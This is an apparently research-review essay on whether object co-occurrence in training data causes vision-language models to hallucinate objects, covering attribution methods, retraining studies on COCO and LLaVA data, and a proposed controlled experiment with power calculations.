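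Those percentages don't mean that K-FAC failed. Sentences that mention one name are far more common than sentences that mention both, so 19% may still be a large over-representation. Single mentions may also have helped the model learn the fact, and for less frequent names the researchers had removed single-mention sentences too. But someone who read only the top ten could easily conclude that the pairing hardly mattered. Similarly, co-occurrence could still have had an effect even if the list of influential captions were full of chairs without tables, so the procedure compares each group with its share of the data.

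About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Many captions are short, so "a chair" could outrank a longer, more relevant description of a dining room. Comparing captions of similar length would reduce this.

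### Estimates can differ from the effects of real changes

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of estimates from methods that follow a model through its training steps instead of using only its final parameters. For each tested example, they repeated the training run with that example left out of one step and recorded the actual change in the model's loss.

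For Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model fine-tuned on instructions, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes was 0.16–0.33, depending on the learning rate. The standard method assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one developers normally use. Correcting this assumption raised the correlations to 0.28–0.67 for Llama, and from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2. EK-FAC works differently, so its accuracy could be better or worse, but assuming the wrong training algorithm can evidently make a ranking much less accurate.

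Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested EK-FAC scores by changing the data. They studied a model's tendency to say that it could not answer a question. For four language models with one to seven billion parameters, they ranked the instruction data by its estimated influence on 300 such responses. They then took either the 2.5% of examples predicted to help most or the 2.5% predicted to harm most, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained the model with the data in the same order.

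Neither change reliably moved the behaviour in the predicted direction or had more effect than changing random examples, and some changes had the opposite effect. This result is more discouraging than that of Kowal and colleagues, and it may be more relevant to hallucinated chairs, because Luo and colleagues used ordinary instruction data with no large group of deliberately bad examples. Captions that mention tables with chairs are not deliberately bad either.

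Rewriting the responses in the selected examples worked much better than deleting or reweighting those examples, and better than rewriting random ones. But the improvement is weak evidence about what caused the original behaviour, because a rewritten response teaches the model something new. If an experimenter rewrote influential captions to say that tables had no chairs, the model might hallucinate fewer chairs even if it had learned to associate chairs with tables entirely from text.

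### Methods can disagree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. The methods used gradients, the models' internal states, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training examples, while those that used different kinds agreed little, to a degree that varied by task. The choice of method could therefore determine whether captions that mention both tables and chairs rank at the top.

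All these tests of reliability used language models without images. Attribution could be harder in VLMs, since image tokens made up 93% of the sequence in MOSAIC's captioning data. Yao and colleagues also found that the rankings depended on numerical details. When they replaced EK-FAC with an iterative method, none of the ten most influential examples after 10 iterations were still in the top ten after 160. Another approximation gave very stable rankings, with a correlation of 0.99 between different samples of the data, but only because it left the gradients almost unchanged. It in effect skipped the curvature correction, which gives the wrong ranking in the toy model.

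A researcher should therefore use at least two methods of different kinds and include BM25 as a baseline. Given the caption "a wooden dining table surrounded by chairs", BM25 will give high ranks to training captions that mention both objects, just because they share words with the query. If influence functions over-represent these captions only as much as BM25 does, word matching could explain the result, which would then be little evidence of what the model learned.

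## Retraining on data with altered co-occurrence

The direct way to test whether co-occurrence in the training data causes hallucination is to change how often objects appear together, retrain the model and see whether its errors change. Several studies have come close to this, mostly to reduce hallucination rather than to explain it. They usually changed several things about the data at once, so a lower error rate after retraining may have causes other than the change in co-occurrence.

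### Swapping objects in captions

Biten and colleagues, who called co-occurrence the main cause of hallucination, altered the training captions of two captioning systems, UpDown and AoA. They first gave each system a list of the objects in the picture as an extra input. The list came from COCO's labels during training and from an object detector during testing.

Then, in a caption that mentioned objects i and j, they kept i and replaced j with another object, k, in both the caption and the list. "A person is playing with a dog" could become "a fork is playing with a dog", although the system still received the visual features of the original picture. They also removed adjectives, so that "a small black cat" would not become "a small black elephant". The system received the original or the altered caption with equal probability.

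They tried three rules for choosing k:

- **Uniform:** every object class is equally likely.
- **Inverse:** the more often a class appears with i in the dataset, the less likely it is.
- **Updating:** the same as inverse, except that each swap changes the counts, adding one to the pair i and k and subtracting one from the pair i and j. Over time, all pairs become about equally common.

The table shows the share of captions with a hallucinated object.

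| Training | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Object list added | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| List and uniform swaps | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| List and inverse swaps | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| List and updating swaps | 5.9% | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the object list, which doesn't change any pairs. The best swaps removed a further 0.5 points for UpDown (about 25 of the 5,000 test captions) and 0.9 points for AoA (about 45).

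Even these small gains may have little to do with changing which objects appear together. When Biten and colleagues left the adjectives in, UpDown trained with updating swaps hallucinated in 6.5% of captions, slightly more than with no swaps. They suspect the system had learned to link phrases such as "cute little" with whatever object replaced the child. But they did not train a system on captions with the adjectives removed and the objects unchanged, so removing the adjectives might account for some of the gain.

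Another of their experiments suggests that UpDown learned from the swaps to rely on the object list. They blanked out one input at a time during testing. With the visual features blanked out, updating swaps lowered the hallucination rate from 35.8% to 20.2%. With the object list blanked out, the rate was 9.2% without swaps and between 9.2% and 9.8% with them. If the swaps had weakened a learned link between objects, the system should also have made fewer errors when it worked from the picture alone. Learning to rely on the list would make sense, because each altered caption agreed with the list and contradicted the picture. The evidence is indirect, since the system had never trained with a blank input.

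The swaps also changed how often each object appears. People are far more common than toasters in COCO, but the uniform rule inserts as many toasters as people. Because this evens out object frequencies as well as pair frequencies, the experiment can't separate their effects.

In *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made similar swaps and got the opposite result. They hid one object word in each COCO caption and had BERT, a language model, fill in a different one that fit the sentence, which produced about 650,000 false captions. Ordinary training on the real and false captions together raised the share of the model's captions with a hallucination from 7.3% to 8.0%.

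BERT's choices probably included many commonly co-occurring objects, so the increase fits the training-data claim. But training on false captions could easily make a model less accurate regardless of which objects they paired. The training method also mattered. On the same data, two methods designed to separate the effect of the image from whether a caption was true or false gave rates of 6.8% and 7.0%.

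### Cleaning and rebalancing LLaVA's instruction data

GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's instruction data without seeing the images, so the data contains false statements as well as pairs of objects that often appear together. In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) first removed false statements, then added examples that place objects with others they rarely appear with. They trained a model after each step, so the effects of the two steps can be compared.

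For the cleaning step, a program split each answer into claims about objects, attributes and relations. ChatGPT turned each claim into a question, and three VLMs answered it from the image. When their answers agreed too little with the claim, ChatGPT deleted the claim. The share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 28.1% to 8.3%, and the answers became about 9% shorter. (Li and colleagues found almost no hallucinations in LLaVA's training captions, but they checked only COCO's object classes. Yu and colleagues also used an object detector that isn't limited to those classes.)

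Cleaning the training text mainly tests the effect of false statements, but it also changes which objects the text mentions together. If GPT-4 mentioned chairs when describing an image of a table without any, deleting the chairs removes a table-and-chair pair from the text.

The second step, rebalancing, takes an object that was hallucinated in the data, such as a car, and finds the object in the same answer that most often appears with it, such as a road. Every other object i then gets a score:

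score(i) = [n* / nᵢ] × [mᵢ / n*] = mᵢ / nᵢ

Here n* is how often cars and roads appear together, nᵢ is how often i appears with cars, and mᵢ is how often i appears with roads. If nᵢ is zero, the formula uses 1. The first bracket cannot go below 1, and the second cannot go above 1. A high score means that the object often appears with roads but rarely with cars. Suppose horses appear 300 times with roads and 20 times with cars, and traffic lights 2,000 times with roads and 1,900 times with cars. Horses score 15 and traffic lights about 1, so the car goes into a picture of horses. An image generator draws the car, a program pastes it in, and the new training text says that there is also a car in the image.

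In the invented dataset of 100,000 captions, adding 3,000 that put chairs in scenes without tables lowers the PMI of table and chair only from 2.32 to 2.04 bits. 60% of the table captions still mention a chair, and chairs are now more common overall. So a model that followed conditional frequency would hallucinate as many chairs beside tables as before, and one that followed base rates would hallucinate more of them.

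Yu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on the original, cleaned and rebalanced data for 10,000 steps each, so longer training can't explain the differences. They updated only the connector, which left any association in the language model or the vision encoder in place.

The table shows the resulting accuracy on POPE, the share of present objects that the model correctly confirms, and the false-positive rate. The last two are calculated from the published scores. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, so the share confirmed is F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1), and the false-positive rate follows from that share and the accuracy. Each cell gives the values for the original, cleaned and rebalanced data in that order.

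| POPE split | Accuracy | False positives | Present objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.1% → 79.1% → 80.1% | 37% → 25% → 21% | 87% → 84% → 82% |
| Popular | 65.6% → 74.0% → 76.3% | 56% → 31% → 22% | 87% → 79% → 75% |
| Co-occurrence | 63.2% → 68.5% → 71.9% | 62% → 44% → 37% | 88% → 81% → 81% |

Cleaning raised accuracy by 4.0, 8.4 and 5.3 points on the three splits, and rebalancing raised it by a further 1.0, 2.3 and 3.4. Cleaning had the larger effect on every split, but the largest gain from rebalancing was on the co-occurrence split, as the training-data claim predicts.

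Unlike accuracy, the false-positive rate improved most on the popular split. Rebalancing lowered it by about 9 points there, 7 on the co-occurrence split and 4 on the random split. The accuracy results look more favorable to the claim because the model also confirmed fewer present objects on the popular split, which offset part of its accuracy gain there.

That last difference is suspicious because POPE asks the same questions about present objects in every split, so the share confirmed should be the same. For the rebalanced data it ranges from 75% to 82%, too wide to explain by rounding and probably too wide for random variation in the model's answers. If the true share was the same on every split, the accuracy figures are the better guide and the claim's prediction holds. Even then, the co-occurrence split gained only 1.1 points more than the popular split, about 33 of 3,000 questions.

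The errors in free descriptions are easier to interpret. The table shows the share of sentences with each kind of error for the original, cleaned and rebalanced data.

| Model | Absent objects | Wrong relations | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.0% → 19.6% → 16.6% | 34.8% → 20.5% → 17.1% | 26.3% → 21.9% → 20.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 32.6% → 22.2% → 19.3% | 32.0% → 21.1% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 24.2% → 16.5% |

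Rebalancing reduced mPLUG-Owl's attribute errors, such as wrong colors, by 7.7 points and its mentions of absent objects by 2.9. Putting a car beside a horse changes which objects appear together, but it's hard to see how that alone would help a model get colors right. The added examples probably taught the models something more general, such as to rely more on the image.

One comparison in the study suggests that it matters which objects are paired. When Yu and colleagues dropped the first bracket of the score, which favours objects that rarely appear together, the trained model hallucinated more. Both versions added the same kind of examples, so the extra data alone is less likely to explain the difference. A breakdown by object would give clearer evidence about pairing by showing whether the errors that returned involved the inserted objects.

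### Listing absent companions

Another approach keeps the pictures unchanged and tells the model which commonly co-occurring objects are missing. Kaul and colleagues did this with LLaVA's instruction data. Before each answer, they inserted a list of the objects in the picture with their rough positions, followed by six objects marked "absent".

They sampled the absent objects, weighting each by how often it appears in COCO images with the objects present. They then raised the weights to the tenth power, so an object with twice the weight of another became 1,024 times as likely to be drawn first. For an image with a table but no chairs, "chair: absent" would be a common entry. As with LRV-Instruction, a word count would include this as another table-and-chair pair.

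The table shows the results for an early version of LLaVA with lists based on COCO's labels. The false-positive rates are implied by the published POPE scores. Precision is the share of objects named in free descriptions that were in the image, averaged over object classes.

| Training data | POPE false positives | Present objects confirmed | Precision in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 98% | 79.9% |
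| Lists of present objects | 52% | 95% | 82.4% |
| Lists of present and absent objects | 32% | 88% | 83.2% |

Adding the absent objects cut false positives by about 20 points, but the model also missed more of the objects that were there. In descriptions, where nobody asks about a particular object, adding the absent objects made almost no difference. The model may have mainly learned from them that "no" is often the right answer.

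Kaul and colleagues compared training with absent companions to training with no absent objects, but not to training with absent objects drawn at random, so we can't tell from the result whether the choice of companions mattered. The models also wrote out an object list before answering the test questions. For LLaVA-1.5, precision in descriptions rose from 69.9% to 79.3% after training on the lists, and to 86.1% when the model also wrote a list first. That last step accounts for 6.8 of the 16.2 points gained and required no further change to the training data.

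### Training on edited images

In *See Different, Think Better*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the pictures as well as the text. A language model replaced one element of an image's caption, for instance changing the grass under a herd of zebras to a sandy desert. An image generator then redrew the picture to match the new caption while keeping the original outlines. After discarding poor results, they had 5,051 new images to go with 1,719 originals.

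They wrote about 50,000 questions and answers for these images. Some questions appear with both the original and the redrawn picture and have a different answer for each, so a model can't get both right by relying on what usually appears with zebras. The table shows how further training on this data changed accuracy on POPE. It also shows the implied false-positive rates on the co-occurrence split.

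| Model | Random (points) | Popular (points) | Co-occurrence (points) | False positives, co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | +2.2 | +1.2 | +0.5 | 14.6% → 15.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | +2.9 | +5.2 | +2.7 | 47.2% → 36.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 | 8.7% → 10.7% |

All three models either improved least on the co-occurrence split or got worse on it. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 improved, which Dai and colleagues take as support for their idea that unusual combinations weaken spurious correlations. But LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on this split rose because it recognised more of the objects that were present, and its false positives did not fall.

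This is only weak evidence against the training-data claim, because many of the edits hardly changed the pairs that POPE tests. The language model was told to make words more detailed, with examples such as replacing "bird" with "a majestic eagle". Replacing a bird in a tree with an eagle still leaves a bird in a tree. Changing grass to desert alters the scene, but neither is among COCO's 80 object classes.

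The clearest improvement, for MiniGPT-v2, may have causes other than the edits to the pictures. A larger VLM wrote the answers and three other VLMs checked them, so MiniGPT-v2 may have improved by learning from better models. It also answered yes less often, and the share of present objects it confirmed fell from about 93% to 88%. Training on the same number of questions about unedited pictures would have shown how much the edits contributed.

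### Removing examples from the data

Both of the last two methods add material, which makes it hard to rule out an effect of the additions themselves. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* describes the opposite approach, removing part of LLaVA's instruction data and training LLaVA-1.5 on the rest. The researchers ranked the examples by how much their words depended on the image. For each word, they compared its probability given the clear image with its probability given a very noisy one:

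dependence = (p_clear − p_noisy) / (the larger of the two)

If the probability of "chairs" is 0.60 with the clear image and 0.54 with the noisy one, the word's dependence on the image is 0.1. An example's score is the sum of this dependence over its words. The table shows the share of captions with a hallucination after training on the remaining data. Without any removal, the share was 57.0%.

| Examples removed | 10% of the data | 20% of the data |
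|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.8% | 50.4% |
| Least dependent on the image | 49.2% | 46.8% |
| Most dependent on the image | 44.4% | 48.4% |

Familiar patterns, such as tables appearing with chairs, would let a language model predict much of the text that depends least on the image. If those patterns cause hallucination, removing this text should help more than removing random examples, and it did, by 3.6 points at both levels. But removing the 10% that depended most on the image helped even more. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* suggests that such examples contain both useful visual detail and false statements. This is consistent with another result of removing them, which was that the model named fewer of the objects that were present.

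These differences may partly be noise. Each figure comes from a single training run, and all are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 captions. With that many captions, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, before counting the variation between training runs. Each model also made two passes over its data, so removing examples shortened the training. More importantly for the claim, the researchers did not count object pairs before or after the removal, so it is unclear whether any of the three selections changed how often tables appeared with chairs.

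### From a remedy to a cause

Each of these studies found a change to the data that reduced some errors. To conclude that the original pairings caused those errors, one has to rule out other ways the change could have helped.

Hallucinations can fall substantially even when the object pairings in the training data stay the same. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, trained captioning systems on the same COCO captions with different versions of the CLIP encoder. The share of captions with a hallucination was 17.9% with a small encoder that divides the image into coarse patches, 14.7% with one that uses finer patches, and 11.6% with a larger encoder and slightly finer patches still, a drop of about a third overall. Obliviate, which changes only a model's output layer, also reduced hallucinations without altering the pairings.

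Shortening captions can have an even larger effect. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* tests a training method that lets a model learn to stop earlier. On the same LLaVA instruction data, the average caption shrank from 105 to 57 words or word parts, and the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 57.0% to 24.4%. The captions also named fewer of the objects that were present. Yu and colleagues compared descriptions of similar length, so length is unlikely to explain their results.

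A general shift towards "no" is harder to rule out because it can produce the same pattern that the training-data claim predicts. MiniGPT-4's false-positive rates after cleaning were 25%, 31% and 44% on the random, popular and co-occurrence splits. If rebalancing only lowered the odds of a "yes" by 26% on every question, without changing how the model treats particular pairs, the rates would fall to about 20%, 25% and 37%. The fall would be largest on the co-occurrence split because the same change in odds moves a rate more when that rate is closer to 50%.

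The same shift would also lower the share of present objects the model confirms from 81% to 76%. The published scores imply a smaller fall, to about 79% on average. Rebalancing therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to tell present objects from absent ones, and the shift toward answering no explains only part of the gain. But better object recognition in general would have the same effect.

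Failed remedies are hard to interpret too. Yu and colleagues trained only MiniGPT-4's connector, and Dai, Li and colleagues started from VLMs that had already learned from other captions and instructions. If a model had already learned to associate tables with chairs, a few thousand unusual pictures might not undo it. A small effect is therefore weak evidence about whether co-occurrence in the earlier data caused the errors.

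Defenders of the training-data claim can reasonably reply that better labels, more data, shorter captions and a shift towards answering "no" should all reduce errors fairly broadly. Suppose researchers made tables and chairs appear together less often in the training data but left the co-occurrence of keyboards and monitors unchanged. If the retrained model hallucinated fewer chairs beside tables but as many keyboards beside monitors as before, none of those explanations would fit the result well. They would fit even less well if the model still recognised real chairs and hallucinated as many chairs as before in pictures without tables.

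None of these studies reports such a result. The closest is Biten and colleagues' separate analysis of test images containing a pair of objects that appears together fewer than 200 times in COCO, which made up 23.6% of the test set. On these images, the original systems hallucinated in about 2 percentage points more captions than they did overall, and the systems with updating swaps had a larger advantage. But that advantage includes the effect of the object list. The analysis also sorts images by the unusual pairs they contain, whereas the claim is about images where an object's usual companion is missing.

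The overall score on POPE's co-occurrence split is too coarse to show whether altering object pairs in the training data caused an improvement. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to distinguish images from slightly altered copies, false positives fell most on this split, even though the training was not designed to change which objects appeared together.

Yu and colleagues could analyze their existing data further, because they know which objects they inserted into which scenes. If co-occurrence contributes to hallucination, rebalancing should have reduced false reports of the inserted objects beside things they usually appear with more than it reduced false reports of equally common objects that were not inserted. A new experiment could make that comparison fairer by matching the altered and unaltered pairs before training.

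## Designing an experiment that isolates co-occurrence

A direct test of whether co-occurrence in training data causes hallucination has to change how often tables and chairs appear together without changing how often each appears. Deleting examples that contain both would make both objects rarer, and adding examples that separate them, as Yu and colleagues did, makes the added objects more common.

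Swapping examples avoids both problems. Suppose each caption in the invented corpus of 100,000 comes with a picture, and 6,000 of these examples contain both a table and a chair. The experimenter removes 4,800 of them, along with 4,800 examples that contain neither object, then adds 4,800 with only a table and 4,800 with only a chair. Each object still appears in the same number of examples, and the corpus stays the same size. Smaller swaps give intermediate levels of co-occurrence.

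| Example contains | Original | One third of the swaps | Two thirds | All swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table and chair | 6,000 | 4,400 | 2,800 | 1,200 |
| Table only | 4,000 | 5,600 | 7,200 | 8,800 |
| Chair only | 6,000 | 7,600 | 9,200 | 10,800 |
| Neither | 84,000 | 82,400 | 80,800 | 79,200 |
| *Share of table examples with a chair* | 60% | 44% | 28% | 12% |
| *PMI of table and chair (bits)* | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.22 | 0 |

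After all the swaps, chairs appear in 12% of examples with a table and 12% of examples without a table, so a table no longer predicts a chair.

The closest precedent, a text-only study, shows why the base rates matter. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to early checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model. They replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, with unrelated ones, then repeated the next 150 to 500 steps of training. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either half, the model did not learn the facts at all. Replacing only the documents that mentioned both halves still removed some mentions of each name, so it did not isolate the effect of the pairing.

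### Choosing the replacements

An "only a table" example should have no chair in its picture or caption. In instruction data, this rule should cover the whole conversation, because a table in one answer and a chair in the next still co-occur.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, had a similar problem when they removed facts from Persian text and continued training an English language model on the rest. Removing sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact lowered accuracy in Persian from 46.6% to 40.0%, while removing every sentence that mentioned the fact's subject lowered it to 32.4%. They suspect that the model had been learning the facts from neighbouring sentences.

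The replacements should also resemble the examples they replace in caption length, type of room and number of objects. Otherwise, the new table pictures might mostly show coffee tables and the new chair pictures might mostly show offices, so the experiment would change the scenes as well as how often tables and chairs appear together.

Other objects can also preserve the link. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, balanced gender and occupation in CLIP's training data. They note that a model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, which appear with men elsewhere in the data. Plates could similarly connect tables to chairs. But when they also balanced a long list of concepts that could form such indirect links, the associations between gender and occupation became harder to remove, probably because the balancing requirements conflicted.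 Matching on a few closely associated objects, such as plates and tablecloths, is more realistic than matching on everything.

Each replacement should appear at the same point in training as the example it replaces, because *LMEnt* (2025) suggests that when a fact appears in training may affect whether a model learns it. The replacements should also vary. When Oji and colleagues replaced the removed sentences with neutral template sentences, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, possibly because the templates were repetitive.

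### Control arms

One control arm swaps 9,600 examples that contain neither object for 9,600 others that also contain neither. If false reports of chairs fall as much in this arm as in the fully altered one, the pairing is not responsible. Oji and colleagues used a similar control. They removed about as much text at random but kept every sentence that mentioned the facts' subjects or objects. Accuracy was 47.2%, almost the same as with the full text.

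A stricter control breaks up a different pair of co-occurring objects, such as keyboards and monitors. Each arm should then reduce hallucinations involving its own pair without affecting those involving the other.

Two further arms separate the effects of language from those of vision. In the captions-only arm, the experimenter keeps every picture but removes the mention of a chair from 4,800 captions that mention both a table and a chair. The experimenter then adds a mention of a chair to 4,800 captions that mention neither, using pictures that show a chair but no table. All the captions remain true. However, the model may learn to leave out chairs that it can see beside tables, so the experimenter also has to check how often it mentions chairs that are present.

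The images-only arm keeps every caption. Where a picture shows a table and an unmentioned chair, the experimenter substitutes a similar picture without the chair. To keep chairs equally common, other substitutions add unmentioned chairs to scenes without tables. This arm can't alter the 6,000 examples whose captions mention both objects, because a caption that mentions a missing chair would directly teach the model to hallucinate. If there are too few suitable pictures for 4,800 changes of each kind, a fair comparison needs a captions-only arm of the same reduced size.

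Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, show that an experiment that varies only the captions is feasible. They trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on the same 373,528 images, with eight versions of the captions and three runs for each, to test whether captions that describe where objects are would teach CLIP to tell left from right. Accuracy stayed at chance, about 50%, even when every caption included such a description.

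### What each explanation predicts

The main prediction of the training-data claim is that false reports of chairs will become less frequent in images that contain tables, but not in other images. The accompanying table compares the claim's predictions with those of two other explanations.

| Measurement | Learned pairing | General shift towards "no" | Better recognition of all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
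| Absent chairs reported beside tables | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Absent chairs reported where there is no table | Same or slight rise | Fall | Fall |
| Absent keyboards reported beside monitors | Same | Fall | Fall |
| Real chairs recognised | About the same | Fall | Rise |

The slight rise is possible because the swaps put more chairs in scenes without tables, raising the share of those scenes that contain a chair from 6.7% to 12%. Such a rise would be strong evidence for the claim, because neither of the other explanations predicts it. The main test of whether the model recognises real chairs should use chairs in plain view, because a model that had used the table to recognise a half-hidden chair may now miss it.

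The intermediate levels test for a dose-response relation. If the pairing causes the errors, the error rate should fall further as the experimenter breaks up more pairs. Suppose the false-positive rate is 20% with the original data and 12% after all the swaps. If errors follow the share of table examples that contain a chair, the two intermediate rates should be about 17.3% and 14.7%. If they follow PMI, the rates should be about 18.5% and 16.2%. Distinguishing these two predictions would take a much larger experiment than detecting a downward trend.

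Researchers may not find a dose-response relation even when they expect one. When Luo and colleagues varied the training weight of influential examples, the behaviour they measured did not change consistently with it.

### How many test images

The test needs photographs of tables without chairs that none of the models saw in training. To distinguish error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of images per arm is approximately

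n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 20% and 12%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1056) / 0.0064 ≈ 325.

Smaller effects need many more images. Distinguishing 20% from 16% takes about 1,440 per arm.

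Using the same photographs in every arm can reduce how many are needed. If the altered data changes the model's answer from yes to no for 12% of the photographs and from no to yes for 4%, a test that compares the two answers to each photograph would need only about 195 photographs.

A convincing null result requires more images. Estimating a difference near zero to within 2 percentage points takes about 3,100 images per arm if both rates are around 20% and each arm uses separate images. The experimenter should decide before training how small an effect would count as negligible. In one experiment, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou similarly set in advance the range of accuracies that would count as no effect.

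### Why one training run per arm is not enough

These calculations compare two particular models, but the claim is about average results over the random choices in training. Testing one model on more images doesn't show how a second training run on the same data would turn out. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order. They attribute the differences to spreading the work across several processors. In their main experiment, they ran each condition five times.

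With r runs per arm and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

2σ²/r + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n.

Adding images shrinks only the last term. The table shows the approximate power to distinguish 20% from 12%, assuming an invented σ of 3 percentage points.

| Runs per arm | Power with 325 images | Power with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 42% |
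| 3 | 57% | 78% |
| 5 | 64% | 89% |

With one run per arm, even an unlimited number of images would give a power of only 47%. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the experimenter must also estimate σ from only a few runs.

Published values of σ vary widely. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), the POPE scores of three fine-tuning runs of a two-billion-parameter VLM had a standard deviation of 0.09 points. Each score averages over thousands of questions about many objects, so the error rate for a single pair could vary much more. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points on several benchmarks after training on LLaVA's instruction data. All its runs used the same data order, so the variation may be larger when the order also changes.

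Variation between runs can also be larger than the effect under study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter language model and found that accuracy varied more between runs than with any change to the data or training recipe. Learned associations may be especially variable. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which repeated the pretraining of the language model BERT, a measure of gender bias had a standard deviation of 0.11 between pretraining runs. Random variation in the later fine-tuning would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.05.

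Three runs are often too few. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of an image classifier over three runs each and found a difference of 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. A sensible first step is to train on the original data several times to estimate σ for table-and-chair errors, then use that estimate to choose the number of runs. Giving matching runs in different arms the same starting weights and data order should remove some of the noise.

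### A model that already knows the pairing

Fine-tuning an existing VLM takes less compute than training from scratch, but the encoder and the language model may already associate tables with chairs. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different mixtures of text before connecting them to a vision encoder. Including some text about the visual world improved the resulting VLM's answers about images, but the benefit levelled off quickly. If associations between objects behave the same way, a language model could learn that tables have chairs from a small part of its text, and removing most mentions of the pair might not prevent this.

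Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give another reason to doubt a null result from fine-tuning. They trained CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs each, switching some of them between original and balanced data partway through. The models' overall preference for one gender depended mostly on the data used last, even if it made up only the final 10% of training. Their associations between gender and occupation changed gradually with the amount of balanced data, regardless of whether it came first or last. A short period of fine-tuning on altered pairs might therefore leave an old association largely unchanged.

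Adding a pair of invented objects would make a null result for chairs easier to interpret. The experimenter could design and name two objects, show them together in 60% of the examples that contain the first, and show them separately in another arm. If the model learns to hallucinate the second object beside the first, co-occurrence in fine-tuning data can cause hallucination, though this wouldn't show that it causes the errors about chairs. If the model doesn't, the experimenter could conclude little from a null result for chairs.

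Training everything from scratch removes the inherited associations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) does this on a small scale, training image classifiers on chosen combinations of two concepts and testing them on combinations absent from training. For a VLM, the experimenter would also have to control the language model's training text. A compromise is to train a new encoder and connector on altered data but keep an existing language model, though a null result would then apply only to the visual stages.

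### Real or edited pictures

The corpus has only 4,000 examples with a table and no chair, so the 4,800 new ones have to come from elsewhere. Removing chairs from existing photographs keeps the rest of the room the same, but the model might learn that traces of editing mean there is no chair. Unedited photographs avoid this problem but are harder to match.

To guard against this, the experimenter should edit the same number of pictures in the other arms, for example by removing a lamp or replacing one chair with another. The test photographs should be unedited. Training on edited pictures may not carry over to other kinds of image, as Qu and Xie found when they fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted-in objects.

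### Small models and the cost of the experiment

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested whether small models can stand in for large ones by training language models of different sizes on ten datasets and comparing how the choice of data affected their losses. Models with 57 million parameters generally tracked models with 760 million, while using 175 times less computing power. The smallest models, which used 370 times less, were unreliable on two of six tests. *DataDecide* (2025), which compares 25 datasets at 14 model sizes, also finds that some tasks are hard to predict from small models.

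These studies compared whole datasets, whereas breaking up one pair is a much smaller change. A small VLM may also hallucinate chairs mainly because it recognises objects poorly, which would hide an effect of pairing. Running the original and fully altered arms at two model sizes would show whether the effect shrinks or grows with size. Recording the probability of "yes" as well as the answer would help detect small changes.

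The full design has seven arms: the original data, three levels of swaps, the unrelated swaps, captions only and images only. With five runs per arm, it needs 35 training runs. Each of Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's models processed about 29 million image-text pairs, counting repeats, so 35 runs of that length would process about a billion pairs in total, roughly as many as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used for each of their more than 150 models. This comparison doesn't include pretraining the language model. Han and colleagues, who did include language pretraining, used 500,000 GPU-hours for just over 100 experiments, all with the same random seed.

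Testing several pairs in each run would reduce the number of training runs needed per pair. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data, and tests found negligible interactions between them. For object pairs, the experimenter could break up a random half of the pairs in one run and the other half in the next, so that each pair serves as a control for the others. The pairs should not share objects, and they should be rare enough to leave most of the corpus unchanged. Breaking up tables and chairs alone replaces 9.6% of the invented corpus, so ten pairs that common could require replacing nearly all of it.
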